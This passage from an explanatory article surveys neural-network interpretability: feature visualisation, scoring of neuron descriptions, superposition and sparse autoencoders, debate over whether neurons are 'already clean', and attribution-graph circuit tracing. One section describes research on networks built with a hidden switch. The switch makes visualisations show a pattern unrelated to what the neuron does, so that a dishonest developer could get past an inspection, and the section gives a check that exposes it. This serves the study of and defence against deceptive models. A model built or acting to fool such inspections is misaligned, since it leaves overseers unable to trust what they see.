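### Generating a picture by gradient ascent

Feature visualisation, the technique behind the generated images in DeepVisionVR, uses gradients to change a picture. The weights stay fixed, as they do for a gradient map, and the software changes each pixel x in the direction that raises the chosen neuron's activation a:

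- new x = old x + step size × ∂a/∂x

As an example of gradient ascent, suppose a neuron takes two neighbouring pixels as input, each between −1 (black) and 1 (white), and its activation is a = 3x₁ − 2x₂. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and −2 for the second. Starting from mid-grey, where both pixels are 0, a step size of 0.1 changes them to 0.3 and −0.2, which raises the activation from 0 to 1.3. After a few more steps, the first pixel is white, the second is black, and the activation is 5.

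On a full-sized picture, the same procedure usually produces something like television static. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If changing any one of them by 0.01 in the right direction raises the activation by only 0.0001, changing all of them raises it by about 15, although a person would hardly see the difference. The procedure can therefore raise the activation without drawing a recognisable object. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) traces some of the noise to filters that move several pixels at a time, which leave a grid-like pattern in the gradient.

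Researchers make the pictures legible by adding regularisers, which are rules about what a picture may look like. One penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts or rotates the picture slightly before each step, so only patterns that survive small movements can build up. A third keeps the picture close to what a separate model has learned about real photographs.

A regulariser also affects what the user concludes. Suppose the software now maximises the activation minus 2 × (x₁ − x₂)², to discourage sharp differences between the two pixels.

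| Picture | x₁ | x₂ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best picture without the regulariser | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Best picture with the regulariser | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Plain white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron responds far more to a sharp edge than to a light patch, but the regulariser rules out sharp edges. The software therefore draws a light patch, and a user would probably conclude that the neuron detects brightness. Anyone who wants to know whether a network relies on fine patterns, as DeepVisionVR's makers did, has to consider how strongly the software suppressed them. A model of real photographs causes a similar problem, because a user can't tell whether realistic fur in the picture comes from the neuron or from that model.

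### Generated pictures compared with photographs

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) says visualisation has had significant success in explaining many neurons in image networks. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) tested how much people learn from such pictures. Participants saw reference images for one feature map of InceptionV1 and had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Some reference images were generated, and others were photographs that produced extreme activations.

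People chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for random guessing. They were also slower and less confident with the generated images. With only one reference image, their accuracy fell to 65% for generated images and 73% for photographs.

Generated images were clearly informative, but photographs found by searching a collection worked better and are simpler to obtain. The test was also fairly easy, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the feature map's activation range. A person could do well on it without being able to predict the moderate activations that most photographs produce.

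*How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether generated images isolate what causes a neuron's response better than photographs, which contain many things at once. The researchers covered one of two square areas of a photograph and asked people which covering would change a neuron's activation more. People were right 60% of the time with no reference images, 68% with generated ones, and 66–67% with alternatives such as photographs. The generated images helped a little, but the experiment gave no sign that they were better than the alternatives at showing causes.

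Larger networks are not easier to interpret by this measure. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was then almost ten years old, and the most recent ones seemed harder. How well people could predict the responses of a network's neurons was not related to the network's accuracy or the size of its training data.

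### A picture of something the neuron never does

The worst case is a picture that has no connection with how the neuron responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks with this property for *Don't trust your eyes*. One way to do it is to give a neuron two behaviours and a switch:

- activation = (1 − g) × p + g × q

Here p is the neuron's normal response, q is its response to some unrelated pattern, and g is a detector that outputs 0 for photographs and 1 for artificial-looking images. On photographs the neuron computes p, so the network's labels stay the same. But gradient ascent starts from noise, where g is 1, so the software draws a pattern that raises q, which is unrelated to what the neuron does on photographs.

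An ordinary developer would not build such a switch, although a dishonest one could use it to get past an inspection. Geirhos and colleagues also found a more general problem, which is that networks nobody has tampered with process generated images very differently from photographs. They proved that feature visualisation can reliably explain only a very small set of functions unless the user knows something about the network's structure. The proof concerns what can be guaranteed, so it is compatible with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured, but a user can't tell from a picture whether it is misleading.

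A simple check is to find the photographs that activate the neuron most and see whether they contain the pattern in the generated image. This would reveal the switch, because the photographs would match p and the generated image would match q.

### Scoring a written description

Gradient ascent is awkward for language models because a token is either present or absent, so software can't gradually turn one word into another. Researchers more often describe their neurons in words. OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL scored each description by the correlation between the neuron's real activations a and the activations p that GPT-4 predicted from the description, where ā and p̄ are their averages:

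- r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 1, 9 and 0. Both sets average 2.5.

| Token | Real | Predicted | a − ā | p − p̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 3.75 |
| Third | 8 | 9 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 35.75 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 1.25 |

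The products add up to 47. The squared differences add up to 43 for the real activations and 57 for the predictions, so r = 47 ÷ √(43 × 57), or about 0.95. This correlation is close to perfect, although the description completely missed the neuron's response to the fourth token.

The third token dominates the result because correlation multiplies and squares the differences, which gives large activations far more influence than small ones. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 on ten tokens about ships, 2 on ten tokens about cooking, and 0 on the rest. A description that mentions only ships, and predicts 10 for every ship token and 0 elsewhere, scores 0.98, even though it misses one of the neuron's two subjects and half of the tokens that activate it.

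Correlation also ignores scale, so the score would be the same if every prediction were ten times too large. If the test passages are mainly those that activate the neuron most strongly, they may include none about cooking, so the description could score even higher.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions more strictly. They checked whether each neuron responded to all the texts that fitted its description and to no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the descriptions given with the most confidence had high error rates, and there was little or no evidence that the neurons had the effects the descriptions implied. A neuron can respond to a word even if the model doesn't use that response for anything related to the word's meaning.

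### Why neurons seemed to have unrelated jobs

Many descriptions could be poor because of the neuron rather than the tool. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard reading, that cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron simply came to respond to both.

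The leading explanation is superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network representing more features than it has neurons, in directions nearly at right angles to each other. A feature is anything the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is about ships. Superposition depends on features being sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

Two neurons can carry three features in this way if their activations may be negative. Each feature has its own pair of activations:

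- ships: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- law: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair, adds the results and applies ReLU. When only ships are present, the sums are 1 for ships and −0.5 for each of the other subjects. ReLU turns the negative sums into 0, so the later layer correctly reads only ships. When cooking and law are both present, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the readings are 0 for ships and 0.5 each for cooking and law. Both appear at half their strength because the two features interfere with each other. The first neuron responds to all three subjects, so no single label fits it.

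Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a small network that Anthropic trained to store 400 features with only 30 neurons, so features had to share neurons. Such a network may respond well to each feature while looking incoherent to anyone who examines it one neuron at a time.

### Recovering features with a second network

Sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition. The software takes a list of activations a from the original network, turns it into a longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

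- f = ReLU(E × a + b)
- rebuilt activations â = D × f + c

Training adjusts the grids of weights E and D, and the biases b and c, to minimise |a − â|² + λ × (the sum of the features). The first term measures the rebuilding error. The second penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time. In the example above, a well-trained autoencoder would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0), meaning "cooking", and researchers could label that feature more easily than either neuron.

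The labels then describe the second network, which is only an approximation of the first. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much performance is lost as a result. Replacing a language model's activations at one layer with rebuilt ones usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, though converting the loss to computing power was hard to do well, and guessed that the autoencoders could still be useful. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on Stanford University's website, repeats a later criticism that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and controlling concepts in language models.

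Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, using (1, 1) for ships and (1, −1) for cooking. It has as many neurons as features, and the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. But the first neuron still responds equally to both subjects. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't prove superposition, and ruling out superposition wouldn't show that each neuron responds to only one feature.

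### Cammarata's argument that neurons are "already clean"

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped establish the standard view, rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that researchers misread the original examples and that most neurons in modern networks are readable without a second network. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

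Cammarata contends that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This is easy to test. If this is right, the neuron should activate for a picture of a suitable V shape with no cat or car in it, but not for a cat or car with the shape edited out.

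The other original example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and took it as evidence that the network stored "car" across neurons with other functions, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron reads that combination, so the circuit lacks a step needed for superposition.

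InceptionV1's last layer had looked especially hard to interpret, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond to cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

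These results seem to conflict with the finding by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel that newer image networks are no easier to read than the original InceptionV1. Both could be right, because the nine networks in their study differed in many ways, while Cammarata changed only the architecture. The two studies also judged readability by different standards. Zimmermann and colleagues counted correct predictions by people who had no stake in the answer. Repeating their experiment on Cammarata's retrained networks would show whether the neurons are as readable as they look.

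Cammarata gives figures from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The figures are for "poles" instead of neurons, because a neuron in this model can activate positively or negatively, and each sign is a separate pole.

| Share of poles | Cammarata's description |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

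By contrast, the OpenAI study that Cammarata started on GPT-2 XL found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

Most of the neurons that still look mixed follow a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron first learns to detect one thing, then extends to related things. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had not watched this development might think the finished neuron responded to two unrelated things.

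### What counts as one job

The 90% figure depends on how broadly an auditor defines a job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor could call this one job with offshoots, or several jobs. A user relying on the first description could easily mispredict the neuron's activation on a passage about a steam locomotive.

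Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the figure look higher. A neuron whose positive activations concern ships and whose negative activations concern cooking would count as two clean poles. Even if we accept every judgement in the audit, a 90% share of clean poles means that between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and some of those neurons have different jobs at the two poles.

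IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports Nanda's objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. If a neuron counts as readable when someone can explain afterwards how its triggers are related, nearly any mixture of triggers could pass, because a motivated person can find a link between most things. Testing whether a description predicts the neuron's activations is safer, because the description has to be written before anyone sees them.

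### Goodfire's tests of its descriptions

Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses this standard to study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which selects a few groups of neurons to use for each token. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways.

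In the detection test, a language model read a description of a neuron and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the inactive passages were random text. Guessing would score 50% if the test had equal numbers of active and inactive passages. But random text makes the test easy. If a neuron responded only to passages about the *Titanic*, the description "ships" would separate them from random text almost perfectly, even though it would wrongly predict that the neuron responds to ferries.

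A language model that scores 95% can also raise many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the model correctly classifies 95% of the active passages and 95% of the inactive ones. It would flag 95 active passages and 495 inactive ones, so the neuron would be active in only 16% of the flagged passages.

The simulation test goes further than OpenAI's correlation because it measures an effect on the model. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. Where the neuron was highly active, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. This result is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, though only for strong activations.

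In a third test, a language model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be very difficult with a wrong description. However, a description can pass by identifying one strong trigger, so the test would not reveal a second subject that the description had left out.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. They argue that weak activations matter less, because removing the weakest 92.2% of them for each token raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. But Bushnaq warned about sparse autoencoders that a small rise in a good model's loss can undo a large amount of training. The same applies here, so the 2.9% rise may matter more than it seems.

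### What a neuron adds to the answer

Anthropic's November 2026 research examines what neurons output as well as what activates them. Language models alternate attention layers with layers of ordinary neurons. Each neuron adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The neuron always adds its activation multiplied by one fixed list of numbers, so even a neuron with many triggers can have only one kind of effect, which varies in size and sign.

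Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John", because the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

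Shone and Dunlap read these effects with a tool called the J-lens, which draws on work in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) on finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

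This 1% measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, so it does not confirm that figure. The "John" neuron could count as polysemantic when judged by the inputs that trigger it, but as having a single job when judged by its effect. The older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs can therefore be correct, even if it matters less than researchers thought. A neuron's effect is often more useful than its triggers for explaining an answer, but a user who knows only that a neuron promotes "John" can't predict when it will do so.

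Neurons chosen this way also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Their advantage is that they need no further training or labelled data.

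Other recent work supports a more limited version of Cammarata's position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, which removes one reason for training an autoencoder. Linsefors (2026) suggests in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that both sides may be right about different parts of the model. Information needs more compression in the residual stream, which may well use superposition, but in the neurons the interference would probably cause too much noise. If so, the information passing between neurons would still be hard to read even if every neuron were labelled.

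### From readable neurons to a readable network

More broadly, Nanda finds the work interesting but does not think it greatly changes the outlook for the field, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. In the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the strict tests of OpenAI's descriptions, considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another critic quoted there, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

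Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% describe different things. Cammarata counts neurons that seem to have one main job, while Hilton is concerned with how much of the whole computation anyone understands. Someone could identify the main job of nearly every neuron and still not understand how the network works as a whole. Cammarata acknowledges that the findings are not a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

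The choice of text is a further problem. Shone and Dunlap note that earlier researchers found descriptions of a neuron changing with the dataset used to produce them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of this research is to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations, because they are rare or absent in the text used to produce it.

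Larger models also need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found this across 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the limit in Goodfire's test. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. In Goodfire's own test model, the share rose from 7.8% to about 18% when the count included a group of always-on neurons that the original test had left alone.

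Many of the neurons a model needs to predict a token probably handle grammar and other general matters that have little to do with why it predicted one word rather than another, but we can't tell which ones from their descriptions.

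## How much of a language model's decision can a circuit diagram capture?

A circuit diagram can capture a few of the steps that led a language model to one answer, but it leaves out most of the computation. In the best cases, researchers have confirmed the steps it shows by changing the model. The diagram is a graph of the model's internal parts, with links that show how they combined to produce an output. Labels for individual neurons, by contrast, don't show which neurons affected which others on a given prompt.

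### Why a strong attention link need not be a cause

The simplest diagram of links inside a language model is an attention map. For one attention head, it shows the proportions in which each token draws on the tokens before it. Parhar's viewer stacks these same numbers into a 3D block. People often take a bright cell in the map to mean that the model based its answer on the corresponding word.

But the proportion is only half of the calculation. Suppose a model has to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and at the last word one attention head draws mostly on "the".

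| Token | Proportion | Effect on the score for "Austin" if copied in full | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Dallas | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |

The map would show a bright link to "the" and a faint one to "Dallas", although only "Dallas" made a difference.

A token's position may also hold information about something other than that token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, rhymed with a line ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model began the second line, and changing them there affected that line's final word. A strong link to a line break would look like noise in an attention map.

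### Building a readable copy of the model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the attribution graph, a circuit diagram that covers one prompt and one output token. They first train a substitute for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts that layer's output:

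- features at layer ℓ: fℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓ × xℓ)
- predicted output of layer ℓ: ŷℓ = D₁→ℓ × f₁ + D₂→ℓ × f₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ × fℓ

Here xℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E and D are grids of weights, and JumpReLU sets any number below a threshold to zero. A feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later layer. Training reduces the prediction error while penalising active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

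Substituting the transcoder for the neurons gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. A random token would almost never match, and Ameisen and colleagues made the test harder by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. But a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't be relied on to explain the original's answers.

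Match rates also depend heavily on the model and the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match rate between an open model with 0.6 billion weights and its replacement, on prompts from the paper's own experiments.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the original activations. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoder missed. For example, the small network from the first section gave an output of 8 for inputs of 2 and 3. A replacement that always output 0 would match it on those inputs if an error node added 8.

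### Links, pruning and grouping

The software next freezes the attention proportions, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values from the original run. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

- link from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weights of the links into a feature add up to its total before the threshold, as −2 and 6 from the two inputs added up to h2's activation of 4 in the small network. In a language model, each link's weight combines all the routes from one feature to the other through attention heads and the residual stream.

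The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths, then removes the weakest nodes and links. The default settings typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500.

Researchers read passages that activate each remaining feature, then label the features and group those that play the same role, all by hand. In one prompt about an acronym, three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues combined them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough for everything they wanted to show.

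Labelling features is error-prone even in arithmetic, where the researchers could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Judging from ordinary text, they had thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. No such complete list of cases exists for features that represent subjects such as harmful requests.

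### From Dallas to Austin

In Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when it has to finish the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The simplified graph contains both:

- Dallas → Texas → say Austin → "Austin"
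- capital → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"
- Dallas → "Austin"

Each name stands for a group of features. The "say Austin" group, for example, makes the model more likely to output "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups first, then tested each one in the original model, usually by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation.

| Change | Effect inside the model | New answer |
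|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" falls, "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" falls, "Texas" barely changes | |
| Suppress "say a capital" | | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | | Sacramento |

The last test is the most convincing because an arbitrary disturbance would be very unlikely to produce the capital of California. The researchers took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The test shows that a "state" step can control the answer, but not how much of the original answer came through that step and how much through the shortcut from Dallas.

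To avoid counting a feature's effect twice, Lindsey and colleagues hold the neuron layers' outputs at precalculated values up to a chosen layer. The direct effects up to that layer have to agree with the graph, so the effects inside the model are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

A simple explanation of a circuit can easily claim more than the evidence supports, as one addition problem shows. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91. The results support the separate paths but not this explanation of the exact wrong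 answer.

Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean they matched perfectly in order. The researchers then disturbed the original model and the corrected copy in the same way. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged substantially over many layers, so a graph may be more reliable for each short step than for a long chain.

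### How much of the computation a graph covers

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features instead of error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines them as follows:

- Replacement score: the share of influence on the output that travels all the way from the prompt's tokens without involving an error node.
- Completeness score: the share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes, with more weight for nodes that affect the output more.

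Suppose an output gets 60% of its influence from feature A, 20% from feature B and 20% from an error node. Feature A gets half its influence from the prompt and half from another error node, while feature B gets all its influence from the prompt. The replacement score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) ÷ (1 + 0.6 + 0.2), or about 0.72. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for a path that researchers can trace only part of the way back.

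In a representative graph from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. Pruning a graph lowers its scores because removed nodes count as errors. The next table shows the results for a prompt about an acronym.

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
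|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A diagram with half a dozen boxes covers even less. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these final diagrams, because they often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that detect that a prompt is a maths problem.

More recent figures are only a little higher. *Cross-Layer TopK*, published in November 2026, proposes a method that shares a fixed budget of active features between layers. Averaged over 100 prompts, the method scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for separate transcoders with the same budget. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because a different model or set of prompts could change them as much as a better method would.

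The software also freezes the attention proportions, so neither score penalises a graph for failing to explain them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but omits the interesting step, in which an attention head finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Such a graph could have few error nodes and score well even though it explains almost nothing.

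### What "about a quarter" counts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The figure counts prompts from which the researchers felt they had learned something, so it could include plausible but wrong graphs and leave out accurate but dull ones. It is not a success rate, because there was no known right answer for each prompt and no chance level for comparison. The prompts were also not a random sample of what people ask the model.

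Lindsey and colleagues say that even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms, so the estimate does not mean that the graphs explained a quarter of the model's computation. They drew their published examples from these cases and describe them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as evidence of how common those mechanisms are.

Ameisen and colleagues' examples show several ways a graph can fail to fully explain a model's decision. Asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose B. The graph traced this to features for the label "(B)", but not to how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, which depended on attention. In another example, the model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers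 could not trace why it refused.

A graph also normally shows only active features, although an inactive feature may explain the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names switch off the "can't answer" features. The researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, to find these "can't answer" features.

### Tools for drawing graphs

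Anyone can now draw these graphs for some open models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced a free library and an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) write in *circuit-tracer* that researchers previously needed complicated tools from several libraries. The new library computes the links, displays the graph in a browser for the user to label, and lets the user set features to new values and see how the output changes. Changing the features matters most for reliability, because it lets the user test the graph, which is otherwise only a hypothesis.

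Drawing a graph is quick once somebody has trained the transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. These times cover only the 7,500 most influential features. Training takes much longer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a high-end AI chip, would take about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion weights and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for working with cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs at larger scale.

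Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have since used the graphs together. In the group's report on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the work to biology, where scientists study mechanisms that nobody designed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that takes both pictures and text, but human experts still have to derive the final circuit.

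The labour of interpreting circuits remains a bottleneck. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. On two examples about capitals, the simplified graphs had average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. Two well-studied examples are too few to show that the method works on a prompt whose circuit nobody has already described.

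### Adding attention and using neurons directly

Some newer methods are meant to explain the attention proportions as well. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's publications, lists a July 2025 method that explains attention through pairs of interacting features and adds the result to the graphs. It also lists HeadVis, an interactive viewer for attention heads from May 2026. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) went further by trying to replace every part of GPT-2's attention and neuron layers with readable features. Including attention complicates the graphs because each proportion depends on a feature at one token and a feature at another, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly.

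Arora and colleagues simplify the graph in a different way, by building it from the model's own neurons. This requires no transcoder and leaves no error nodes for the neurons. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

- faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) ÷ (whole model − everything averaged)

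Suppose the whole model favours "are" over "is" after "The parents" by 5 points. Averaging everything reduces the preference to 1 point, while averaging everything except the circuit reduces it to 4.6. The circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.9. Arora and colleagues also average only the circuit, which should remove the preference if the circuit contains everything important.

On sentences like this, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored almost perfectly on both tests. The task is narrow, with four sentence patterns and a choice between singular and plural verb forms. A large circuit's high score may also not apply to the smaller circuit that people read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes earlier work in which the circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

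Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example in the version of Llama trained to follow instructions. Their software selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Strengthening, weakening or reversing each group except the "state" group changed the model's top answer. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

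Two teams found similar steps in different models, using different units, which is encouraging. But Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had found the groups without that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The fact was spread across these neurons, which a diagram with one arrow per step hides, but it was still readable because the neurons generally represented related concepts.

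Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did better than neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison included only neurons above a certain activation, and that nobody had tried the same tracing method on neurons without that cut-off. They admit that a reasonably full neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

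A deeper objection is that more than one circuit may fit the evidence. In the earlier example of a network that outputs min(1, h1 + h2), both neurons had an activation of 1, so a circuit with either neuron alone reproduces the output. Both of these circuits fail Arora and colleagues' second test, because removing either one leaves the output at 1, and only the circuit with both neurons passes both tests.

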